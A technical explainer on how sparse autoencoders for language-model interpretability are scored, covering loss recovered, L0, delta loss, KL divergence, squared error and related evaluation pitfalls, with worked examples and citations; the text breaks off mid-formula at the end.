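# Loss recovered and L0 as measures of sparse autoencoder quality

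## Sparse autoencoders and the two scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes a vector of numbers from an intermediate step of the language model's computation and approximates that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept the language model uses, such as Arabic script or legal terminology. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by breaking the networks into understandable parts.

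Researchers usually publish an SAE with two scores. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's approximation replaces the original vector. L0 is the average number of directions the SAE uses per input. Researchers want high loss recovered at low L0, because it means the SAE approximates the vector faithfully with few directions.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

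A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes a series of vectors, layer by layer, and uses the last one to assign a probability to every possible next token. An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token. The residual stream is the main vector that runs through all the layers. In Pythia-70M, a small open model common in this literature, it holds 512 numbers. Other activations come from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks in the layers, where each number is the output of one neuron.

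Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that no single concept describes when they fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a previously known neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

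Explanations of sparse autoencoders usually start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". If the hypothesis is right, an activation is a sum of the directions of the features present, each weighted by the strength of its feature.

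A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The drawback is interference, where the presence of one feature makes others appear slightly present too. Interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once, because the false signals then stay small and a nonlinear step can filter them out.

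Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, although they interfered with one another. The researchers were cautious about whether large models do the same, writing that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

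A neuron can also come to respond to more than one feature without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token, and a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network is right a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). If the neuron fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Partly for this reason, the group stopped trying to train language models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, and instead decomposed the activations of ordinary models after training.

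### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

If activations really are sparse sums of unknown directions, the task is to find the directions from the activations alone. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder maps the activation x to a list of latent values f, and a decoder maps f back to a reconstruction x̂:

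f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is one latent, and each latent owns one column of D, its direction. The columns together form the dictionary, which normally has many more columns than x has entries. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small over a large collection of activations:

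loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error. The term ‖f‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. The columns of D must have length one. Otherwise training could scale the latent values down and the columns up by the same factor, which would shrink the penalty without making f sparser.

As a made-up example with two dimensions and three latents, let x = (2, 0.5) and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of E equal those directions, b is zero and every entry of c is −0.2. The encoder computes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for latent 1 and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for latent 2. For latent 3 it computes −1.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = −1.8, which ReLU turns into 0, so two of the three latents are active. The decoder adds 1.8 × (1, 0) to 0.3 × (0, 1) and returns x̂ = (1.8, 0.3). The squared error is 0.04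 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the latent values sum to 2.1, so at λ = 0.4 the loss is 0.08 + 0.84 = 0.92.

Latent values of 2 and 0.5 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but the loss would be higher, at 0 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0. The L1 penalty therefore favors underestimating the latent values. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) treats this effect, known as shrinkage, as a central defect of the method. If λ is raised to 1 and the three directions stay the same, latent values of 1.5 and 0 give the lowest loss for this input. This leaves one latent active instead of two but raises the squared error from 0.08 to 0.5, and every SAE involves some version of this tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

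Training does not optimise either of the published scores directly here. The squared error depends only on the activation, whereas loss recovered depends on what the rest of the language model does with the reconstruction. And the L1 penalty is a substitute for a count of active latents, because a count moves in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. Much of the later work on SAE design looks for better ways to get sparsity. The main designs, most of which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out with formulas, work as follows:

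- L1-trained ReLU autoencoders use the loss above. The penalty pushes weak latent values to zero and shrinks the rest.
- Gated autoencoders split the encoder into a path that determines which latents are on and a path that estimates their size. The L1 penalty applies only to the on-off path, so it no longer drags the sizes down.
- TopK autoencoders keep the K largest latent values for each token and set all others to zero, which removes the need for a sparsity penalty.
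- BatchTopK autoencoders keep the K × B largest values across a batch of B tokens. One token can then use more latents than another while the average stays at K.
- JumpReLU autoencoders set a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold, and leave values above the threshold at full size. Their loss penalises the number of active latents itself.

### Latents and features

The literature often uses the word "feature" both for what the SAE learns and for what the language model represents. Most of the difficulty in scoring an SAE comes from the difference between the two. Here, "latent" means a hidden unit of the autoencoder, and "feature" means something the host model represents. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use separate symbols for them in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They suppose that unknown vectors g generated the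 activations, train a dictionary of vectors f, and aim to find, for every g, some f that approximately equals it.

If the vectors g were known, researchers could score a sparse autoencoder by measuring how closely its directions match them. They can do this on synthetic data, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, does so using an artificial model with 16,384 known feature directions. Nobody has such a list for a real language model, which Chanin gives as the reason the field relies on proxy metrics. These are measurable quantities that researchers hope rise and fall with how well the two sets of directions match.

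Researchers haven't settled what the list would contain. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and leaned towards defining it as a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. Nobody can check that by inspecting a smaller network. The features a dictionary shows also depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. The one with 512 latents had a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while the one with 4,096 had three, of which one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one fired on strings that decode to ordinary text. It is hard to say which dictionary matches the model better. The group conjectured that there is some idealised set of features, which dictionaries of different sizes show at different resolutions, but allowed that the "correct number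 of features" might not be a well-posed question.

Fidelity and sparsity serve as proxies for whether an SAE has found the host model's feature directions. If the model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions, then a dictionary of those directions would reconstruct the activations accurately with few latents active. An SAE that does this may therefore have found those directions, though a different dictionary might do equally well on both measures.

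A sparse autoencoder needs both accurate reconstruction and sparsity, since either one alone is trivial to achieve. An autoencoder with two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values, can reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its dictionary is just the original coordinates. An autoencoder whose latents never fire is as sparse as possible but reconstructs nothing.

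### Where the two scores came from

Both scores go back to a pair of papers from autumn 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 8 billion activations. Their first idea for a quality measure was an information-theoretic total that the best dictionary would minimise, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Runs with hundreds of latents active per token could score better on it than much sparser runs. They instead judged dictionaries by reading latents by hand, checking how often each one fired, measuring reconstruction error, and using toy models with known answers.

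They needed a faster way to compare training settings than reading latents. Two of the proxies they consulted most were the average L0 and the language model's loss with the reconstruction in place, which they plotted together as a trade-off between sparsity and explained behaviour. They often rescaled the loss so that 0% meant deleting the MLP's output and 100% meant leaving it intact. On that scale, the 4,096-latent dictionary they studied most closely recovered 79% of the loss, and their 131,072-latent dictionary recovered 94.5%.

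They told readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt", for several reasons. They expected a long tail of features, so that each further point of recovered loss would require more latents than the last. They did not believe that all their latents were clean, so some of the 79% might come from latents nobody could interpret. A model with its MLP deleted may also be an especially bad baseline, which makes anything measured against it look better. Finally, they mentioned informal experiments, without showing the data, in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. This last reason seems the most damaging, since a small MLP explains nothing about a large one. They still held that the 79% measured something real, because deleting individual latents changed the model's predictions in the expected ways. They described themselves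 as "wandering in the dark" on the general problem of recognising good features.

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their main result was that latents scored better on a test of interpretability than neurons or the directions that standard statistical methods find. In this test, GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent, and a second model used the description to predict where the latent would fire. The advantage faded in the later layers. To assess fidelity, they plotted the share of variance left unexplained against the average number of active latents. The curve was smooth, with no knee, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose activations into sparse parts, though they said confirming this would need many more experiments.

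They also tried the substitution test and reported the result among their limitations. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47 nats. They concluded that their dictionaries failed to capture all the information in the layer.

The two scores became a standard pair soon afterwards. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took L0 and loss recovered from Bricken and colleagues, defined them formally, and used them to argue that Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. They too said that the scores do not fully capture quality, and they also had human raters compare the latents. In 2025, *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, criticized most earlier work for measuring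 progress with proxies of unclear practical relevance.

Both proxies are still in use. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new training method and evaluates reconstruction by explained variance and recovered loss at matched L0. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered and L0 alongside newer tests of usefulness. One row of its results combines an excellent loss recovered of 0.972 with a high L0 of 1861.4.

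## Measuring loss recovered

Loss recovered depends heavily on what researchers substitute for the deleted activation and where in the model they do it, so two SAEs with the same percentage can increase the model's loss by very different amounts.

### The procedure

The loss here is cross-entropy loss. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average it over a dataset. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the measurement as three forward passes through the language model, which fit into the following steps:

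1. Choose text that was not in the SAE's training data, and decide which tokens count towards the average.
2. Run the language model normally and record its average loss, CE_intact.
3. Run it again on the same text, but pass each activation at the SAE's site through the SAE and give the reconstruction to the later layers instead. This is called splicing. Record the loss, CE_spliced.
4. Run it a third time with a fixed vector, usually all zeros, in place of every activation. Record the loss, CE_ablated.
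5. Compute the score:

loss recovered = 1 − (CE_spliced − CE_intact) / (CE_ablated − CE_intact)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use this form and define each term as an average over the evaluation dataset. They have to average before dividing because ablation barely changes the loss on some tokens, or even lowers it, which would make a per-token denominator close to zero or negative.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues write the score differently:

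loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H* is the spliced loss, H_orig the intact loss and H₀ the zero-ablated loss. The two formulas are equivalent. Writing the first as a single fraction gives (CE_ablated − CE_spliced) / (CE_ablated − CE_intact), and multiplying the numerator and denominator by −1 gives SAEBench's version.

An SAE that reproduces every activation perfectly scores 100%, and one that always outputs the ablation vector scores 0%. The score is negative if the reconstruction raises the model's loss more than ablation does, and above 100% if the reconstruction lowers the loss.

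### How the baseline and the site change the percentage

The figures in this table are invented, with losses in nats:

| Site and baseline | Intact | Ablated | Spliced | Rise in loss | Loss recovered | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, zero ablation | 3.00 | 10.50 | 3.15 | 0.15 | 98% | 16% |
| Residual stream, mean ablation | 3.00 | 6.00 | 3.15 | 0.15 | 95% | 16% |
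| MLP output, zero ablation | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 80% | 2% |

The first two rows describe the same SAE. Its loss recovered is 1 − 0.15/7.50 = 98% with zero ablation and 1 − 0.15/3.00 = 95% with mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the dataset's average. In both cases, the SAE raises the model's perplexity from about 20.1 to 23.3.

Zero ablation gives the higher score because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model's predictions. The later layers lose all information about the text and receive a vector unlike any in training. A loss of 10.50 nats is equivalent to a uniform guess among about 36,000 tokens.

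Zero ablation also counts loss recovered by an SAE's decoder offset b, even if its latents contribute nothing. An SAE whose latents never fire outputs only b, which training would move to the mean activation, the constant vector with the smallest squared error. In the example, this SAE would have a loss of 6.00 and score 1 − 3.00/7.50 = 60% against the zero baseline. It would score 0% against mean ablation, which seems a fairer floor. Even so, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, SAEBench and *Aligned Training* all use zero ablation.

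The third row describes an SAE on the output of one MLP block. The language model does almost as well without this block as with it, because the residual stream carries the outputs of all the other layers past it. The SAE raises the loss by 0.02 nats, less than a seventh of the increase in the first row, but its loss recovered is 80%, compared with 98% in the first row. Anyone comparing only the percentages would wrongly conclude that the MLP reconstruction harms the model more.

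None of this matters when the SAEs share a site, a language model and an evaluation text. The denominator is then the same for all of them, so the percentage ranks them exactly as the rise in loss does. The percentage misleads in comparisons between layers, models or papers.

### Delta loss

Delta loss is the unnormalized rise in loss, CE_spliced − CE_intact. It needs no ablation run, and its exponential is the factor by which perplexity increases.

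*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports both delta loss and loss recovered. One JumpReLU SAE in its results, with an average of 19 active latents, recovers 92.2% of the loss, but its delta loss is 0.579 nats, which corresponds to a 78% rise in perplexity. A much denser SAE, with 626 active latents, recovers 99.9% at a delta loss of 0.007. Dividing 0.579 by the missing 7.8% gives a gap of about 7.4 nats between the intact and ablated losses. Each percentage point of loss recovered therefore represents roughly 0.07 nats here, which readers couldn't work out from the percentage alone.

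Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) made delta loss their primary measure of fidelity in *Gemma Scope*, although several of them had used loss recovered in earlier work on Gated autoencoders. Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. It covers the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer in the two smaller models. They probably switched because people would use a collection like this to compare sites.

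They found that delta loss, measured in nats, was consistently higher for residual stream SAEs than for MLP and attention SAEs, although the share of variance left unexplained was roughly comparable. They conjecture that this is because a single MLP or attention layer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive, whereas an error in the residual stream reaches them in full. They note that, for the same reason, mean-ablating the residual stream increases loss far more than mean-ablating one layer. Loss recovered divides the increase in loss from splicing by the increase from ablation, so it would have hidden much of the difference between sites.

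Delta loss can mislead too, because a small value may just mean that the site hardly matters to the model's predictions. In the invented example, an MLP SAE that output only zeros would have a delta loss of 0.10, better than the residual stream SAE's 0.15. Publishing the intact, spliced and ablated losses solves both problems, since readers can calculate either measure from them.

Rounding also affects very small values of delta loss. According to *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, SAEBench computes delta loss in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, which limits it to steps of 1/64, or about 0.016 nats. The 0.007 above is less than half a step, so it is presumably an average of several rounded values, and differences of a few thousandths between SAEs probably mean little. The format seems harmless for larger differences, since Lieberum and colleagues found that switching between 32-bit precision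 and bfloat16 had a negligible effect on their plots of delta loss against L0.

### Converting lost performance into training compute

It is hard to tell whether a delta loss of, say, 0.15 nats is large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) suggested comparing the model that uses the SAE's reconstructions with a model that had less training. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 had the loss of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

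Gao and colleagues consider the second figure more natural, because an SAE that explains the model's behavior very poorly can still score high against the zero baseline. Their own SAE illustrates this.

The conversion relies on a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts a language model's loss from the compute used to train it. Researchers use the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the spliced loss, then divide it by the original model's compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss is 1.7 + 1.3 × C^(−0.05), where C is the training compute as a fraction of the original model's. At C = 1 the loss is 3.00. The residual stream SAE in the table had a spliced loss of 3.15, which requires C^(−0.05) = 1.45/1.3, so C is about 0.11. Splicing in an SAE that recovers 98% of the loss would therefore give the model the same loss as one trained with about 11% of the original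 compute.

The compute figure depends strongly on how steep the scaling curve is. If the exponent were −0.15 instead of −0.05, the same spliced loss would correspond to 48% of the compute. Researchers therefore need a well-fitted scaling law for the particular model family, and outsiders rarely have one for a commercial model. This may be why delta loss remains the more common supplement to loss recovered, even though the compute figure is easier to interpret.

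### Comparing whole predictions

Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. An SAE can rearrange the probabilities of all the other tokens without affecting it. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in the whole prediction. If P is the distribution over next tokens with the SAE in place and Q is the original distribution, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

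where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose the intact model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. With the SAE in place, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss on this token is ln 2 in both cases, so the delta loss is zero. The KL divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.42 nats.

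If an SAE raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, the changes can cancel in the average and leave a delta loss near zero. KL divergence is never negative, so its values can't cancel across tokens.

If the evaluation text is sampled from the intact model, the expected delta loss equals KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence with P and Q swapped, and therefore can't be negative. Text written by people follows a different distribution, so the average delta loss on it can be negative.

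In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a KL score with the same form as loss recovered. It is one minus the ratio of the KL divergence under splicing to the KL divergence under zero ablation. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also reports a KL score alongside loss recovered, and describes the KL score as sensitive to shifts in the model's predictions, while loss recovered emphasizes next-token performance.

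But dividing by the effect of zero ablation brings back the baseline problem. With 100 active latents, the BatchTopK autoencoders of Jin and colleagues had KL scores of 0.962 at layer 12 and 0.971 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and 0.989 at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. Some of this variation may come from how much zero ablation harms each model at the layer tested. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by using the KL divergence without dividing by a baseline.

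### Scores at and above 100%

Many recent SAEs score so close to 100% that loss recovered no longer separates them. Jin and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents and between 60 and 120 of them active per token. All except the Matryoshka SAE recovered the full loss at every sparsity level. The Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation from each of several nested subsets of its latents.

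SAEs with a perfect loss recovered score still changed the model's predictions. With 100 active latents, the KL score averaged over five training runs was 0.963 for the group's own method, 0.962 for BatchTopK and 0.960 for Matryoshka, so about 4% of the divergence that zero ablation causes remained.

The KL scores of these SAEs differed by at most 0.003, only slightly more than their loss recovered scores did. On a test of how often a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead, the same SAEs ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. The KL score does at least detect serious damage. The group's method penalizes latents with similar directions, and when they removed the part that restricts the penalty to such latents, the KL score fell to 0.844.

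A score above 100% means that the language model's measured loss on the evaluation text is lower with the reconstruction than with its own activations. Rounding can produce a tiny excess. If the gap between the intact and ablated losses is 7.5 nats, one bfloat16 step of 1/64 changes the score by 0.2 percentage points. Jin and colleagues used SAEBench's code. Every SAE also discards part of the activation, and if that part was hurting predictions on this text, removing it lowers the loss and can produce a larger excess.

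For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an SAE with a negative delta loss, whose loss recovered would therefore be above 100%. But at 64 active latents, its KL divergence was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for a TopK autoencoder, and its normalized squared error was 0.24, compared with 0.13. The paper argues that neither figure indicates poor reconstruction. It attributes the higher squared error to the SAE discarding directions that don't help predict the next token, and the higher KL divergence to the model then giving more probability to the correct token, which moves its predictions away from the original ones.

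An improved prediction must differ from the original, but this argument doesn't establish how much of the fourfold increase in KL divergence comes from improvement and how much from unrelated changes hidden by the average loss. More fundamentally, researchers use SAEs to explain what a language model computes, including its mistakes, so a reconstruction that corrects those mistakes is a less faithful account of the model. For this purpose, a score of 102% departs from the target of 100% just as 98% does.

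### Choices in the evaluation text

The same SAE can also score differently on different texts. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on separate parts of The Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. Their SAEs did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because these are so formulaic. They did worse on Europarl, a multilingual dataset, which the researchers conjecture is because the training text was mostly English. An average over one corpus is weak evidence of how an SAE performs on a language or type of document that was rare in its training data.

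Some papers train and evaluate SAEs on different corpora. *Aligned Training*, for instance, trains on The Pile and evaluates on OpenWebText. Its scores partly measure how well the SAEs transfer to a different corpus, so they can't be compared directly with scores on held-out text from the training corpus. Lieberum and colleagues mostly evaluated on the same distribution they trained on.

They also tested transfer to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 responses that it had generated. SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss on these responses almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. Because the unmodified chat model had sampled the responses from its own probabilities, the delta loss in this test approximately measures KL divergence.

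Context length varies widely between papers. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, while Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in total. Lieberum and colleagues found that squared reconstruction error starts near zero and rises steeply over the first few tokens. For attention SAEs, the error is almost flat after about 100 tokens, and for residual stream SAEs it levels off more gradually. For MLP SAEs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

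Even with this much text, delta loss was too noisy for them to measure the effect of position reliably, but it also seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, particularly in the residual stream. Short contexts contain a larger share of these early tokens, so they may make an SAE look somewhat better.

Researchers must also decide whether to include special tokens, which language models use to mark the start and end of a text and to pad short sequences to a fixed length. Lieberum and colleagues left them out of the training data and the evaluation averages. When training on the chat model, they also left out the fixed tokens that precede the user's message, because these have much larger activations than other tokens and are the same in every document.

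Researchers who leave a token out of the average must still decide whether to splice at its position. If they splice at the start token and the SAE reconstructs its activation badly, the loss can rise at every later token that attends to it, and those tokens count towards the average. A published score is therefore reproducible only if the researchers report which positions they spliced and which they averaged over.

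### The same test in vision models

Many vision models don't predict tokens, so they have no next-token loss to recover, but researchers can still splice in a reconstruction and measure its effect on a later output. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Tail* with DINOv3, a model that turns image patches into vectors. They replaced the patch activations at one layer with reconstructions, ran the remaining layers, and applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that assigns the image to an ImageNet category based on the model's output. They used the same probe for the original and reconstructed activations, and recorded the mean KL divergence between the two sets of predictions and the drop in classification accuracy.

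A TopK autoencoder with 32 active latents had a KL divergence of 0.21 and an accuracy drop of 6 percentage points. With 16 active latents, the KL divergence was 0.34 and the drop was 9 points. A very sparse ReLU autoencoder, with fewer than 7 active latents on average, had a KL divergence of 2.87 and lost 51 points of accuracy. Both metrics are raw changes, like delta loss, so they don't need an ablation baseline, but they depend on the probe, which can only detect damage to information that matters for distinguishing ImageNet categories.

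## What reconstruction error does to the model

An SAE trained on squared error learns to keep its reconstruction close to the original activation. But errors of the same size can damage the model's predictions by different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and barely to changes in others.

### Squared error and variance explained

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between activations and their reconstructions:

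MSE = mean of ‖x − x̂‖²

Some papers also divide it by the number of dimensions. Activations are much larger at some sites than at others, so researchers often compare the error with the total variance of the activations. If x̄ is the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained. An SAE that always outputs x̄ explains 0% of the variance, and a perfect one explains 100%.

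Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both with mean zero, and with variances of 9 and 1. The later layers use only x₂ to choose between two next tokens, giving token A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x₂)). One SAE reproduces x₂ exactly but has an MSE of 1 on x₁. Another reproduces x₁ exactly but always outputs zero for x₂. Both have a total MSE of 1 and explain 1 − 1/10 = 90% of the variance.

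For the activation (3, 1), the model gives token A a probability of 0.88. The probability stays at 0.88 if the first SAE returns (2, 1), and falls to 0.5 if the second SAE returns (3, 0). Both reconstructions have a squared error of 1, but if A is the correct token, the second raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69 nats.

For a small error e = x̂ − x, the KL divergence is approximately ½ eᵀFe, where F is the Fisher information matrix at x. F describes how strongly the predictions change when the activation moves in each direction. Squared error would predict the KL divergence well if the predictions were equally sensitive to every direction. In the example, the only nonzero entry of F is the diagonal entry for the second coordinate.

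Real SAEs can rank differently on squared error and KL divergence. *ScopeSAE* compared a TopK autoencoder with RouteSAE, which chooses which layer's activation to encode. RouteSAE had a higher squared error (0.17 against 0.13) but a lower KL divergence (83 against 109). Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer.

Squared error also rewards an SAE for using its few active latents on whatever varies most. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a version of this for a dictionary of perpendicular directions. A TopK autoencoder keeps a strong signal that lies along one direction, but when other variation is spread evenly over k dimensions, its K active latents capture at most a share of order K log k / k of that variation. With K fixed, this share approaches zero as k grows. Real dictionaries have many more directions than dimensions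 and might do better.

An SAE can reconstruct a dominant direction perfectly without having a latent for it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK autoencoders can reconstruct a single direction without error. Its construction uses two latents that point to either side of the true direction, and their sideways components cancel. If each latent is 80 degrees from the true direction, removing one leaves a squared error more than eight times as large as deleting the entire activation would.

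A lower squared error also does not always mean a better dictionary. On synthetic data, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with fewer active latents than features present, and these SAEs reached a lower squared error than the true dictionary.

Variance explained is also hard to compare between models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that in middle layers at fixed sparsity, variance explained was higher for larger models, but the reconstructions preserved those models' behavior less well. The log attributes the higher variance explained to growing activation variance. This is weak evidence from an informal experiment, but it's another reason to measure the effect on predictions directly.

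### Reconstruction errors and random errors

*SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) compares SAE errors with random errors of the same size. For each activation, Gurnee measured the distance to its SAE reconstruction and drew a random vector at the same distance from the activation. He then replaced the activation with each of the two and computed the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. The experiment used public SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small and about 2 million tokens of text.

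The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. They also raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. For SAEs on attention outputs, the KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times as large.

Gurnee ruled out shrinkage as the main cause. Changing the original activation's length to match the reconstruction's had almost no effect on the predictions, and restoring the reconstruction to the original length slightly raised the KL divergence. The gap also persisted when he replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up over the text couldn't fully explain it.

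The damage varied a lot around the average. When Gurnee compared individual reconstructions with 500 random vectors each, many did about as much damage as the random vectors, and others did far more. Rare tokens don't seem to be the reason, since token frequency had approximately zero correlation with the gap in damage between the reconstructions and the random vectors.

Gurnee and several readers who replied to the post suspected that the random baseline was unfair. Suppose the model uses only 500 of an activation's 1,000 dimensions. A random error puts about half its squared length into the other 500, where it has no effect. By the small-error formula, the random error would do about half as much damage as an error of the same size that lies only in the dimensions the model uses.

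One reader argued that the gap might be a good sign. A random error is nearly perpendicular to every feature direction, so it changes each feature's strength only slightly, and the later layers may filter out these small changes as interference. An error along a few true feature directions changes those features much more, so an SAE with the right directions but slightly wrong latent values could do more damage than random noise. Gurnee replied that SAE reconstructions would then be consistently worse than random errors, but many were not.

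A more realistic baseline removes most of the gap. Apollo Research's *Interim research report* (2024) had tested which directions GPT-2 is sensitive to by pushing activations towards other activations. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that such a push also subtracts part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself. They instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated activations, either real or randomly generated with the mean and covariance of real ones.

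Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap in KL divergence against purely random directions, but the gap was generally much smaller against their new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had almost the same KL divergence as the baseline. Other layers differed considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

"Pathological" therefore seems too strong, but SAE errors still do more damage than purely random ones. They do roughly as much damage as adding an equally large difference between two unrelated activations, which is a concern for a method meant to preserve what matters. Lee and Heimersheim also tested the error directions at various lengths. At equal length, the errors of sparser SAEs generally did more damage, so squared error may understate the harm of a low L0.

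A sum of plausible latents can also affect the model differently than a real activation does. Real activations tend to lie on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from latents, imitating some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties, but the artificial activations lacked these plateaus.

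### Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts

Unexplained variance is often called dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what it consists of, using 329 SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix B to predict each SAE's error from the original activation, then split the error as follows:

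total error = x − x̂

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, with lower shares for wider and denser SAEs. The researchers took this to mean that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces. If B were only correcting shrinkage, Bx would point almost exactly along x, but the cosine similarity between them was about 0.5.

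They measured each part's effect on the loss by adding that part back to the reconstruction and checking how much of the rise in loss disappeared. Each part accounted for a share of the rise roughly proportional to its size, though the linear part perhaps accounted for slightly more. In one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, the two parts were about equal in size, so each should cause roughly half of that SAE's rise in loss.

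The two parts respond differently to scale. In the 2025 journal version, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained at layer 20, for an L0 near 60 and a dictionary of W latents, as

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

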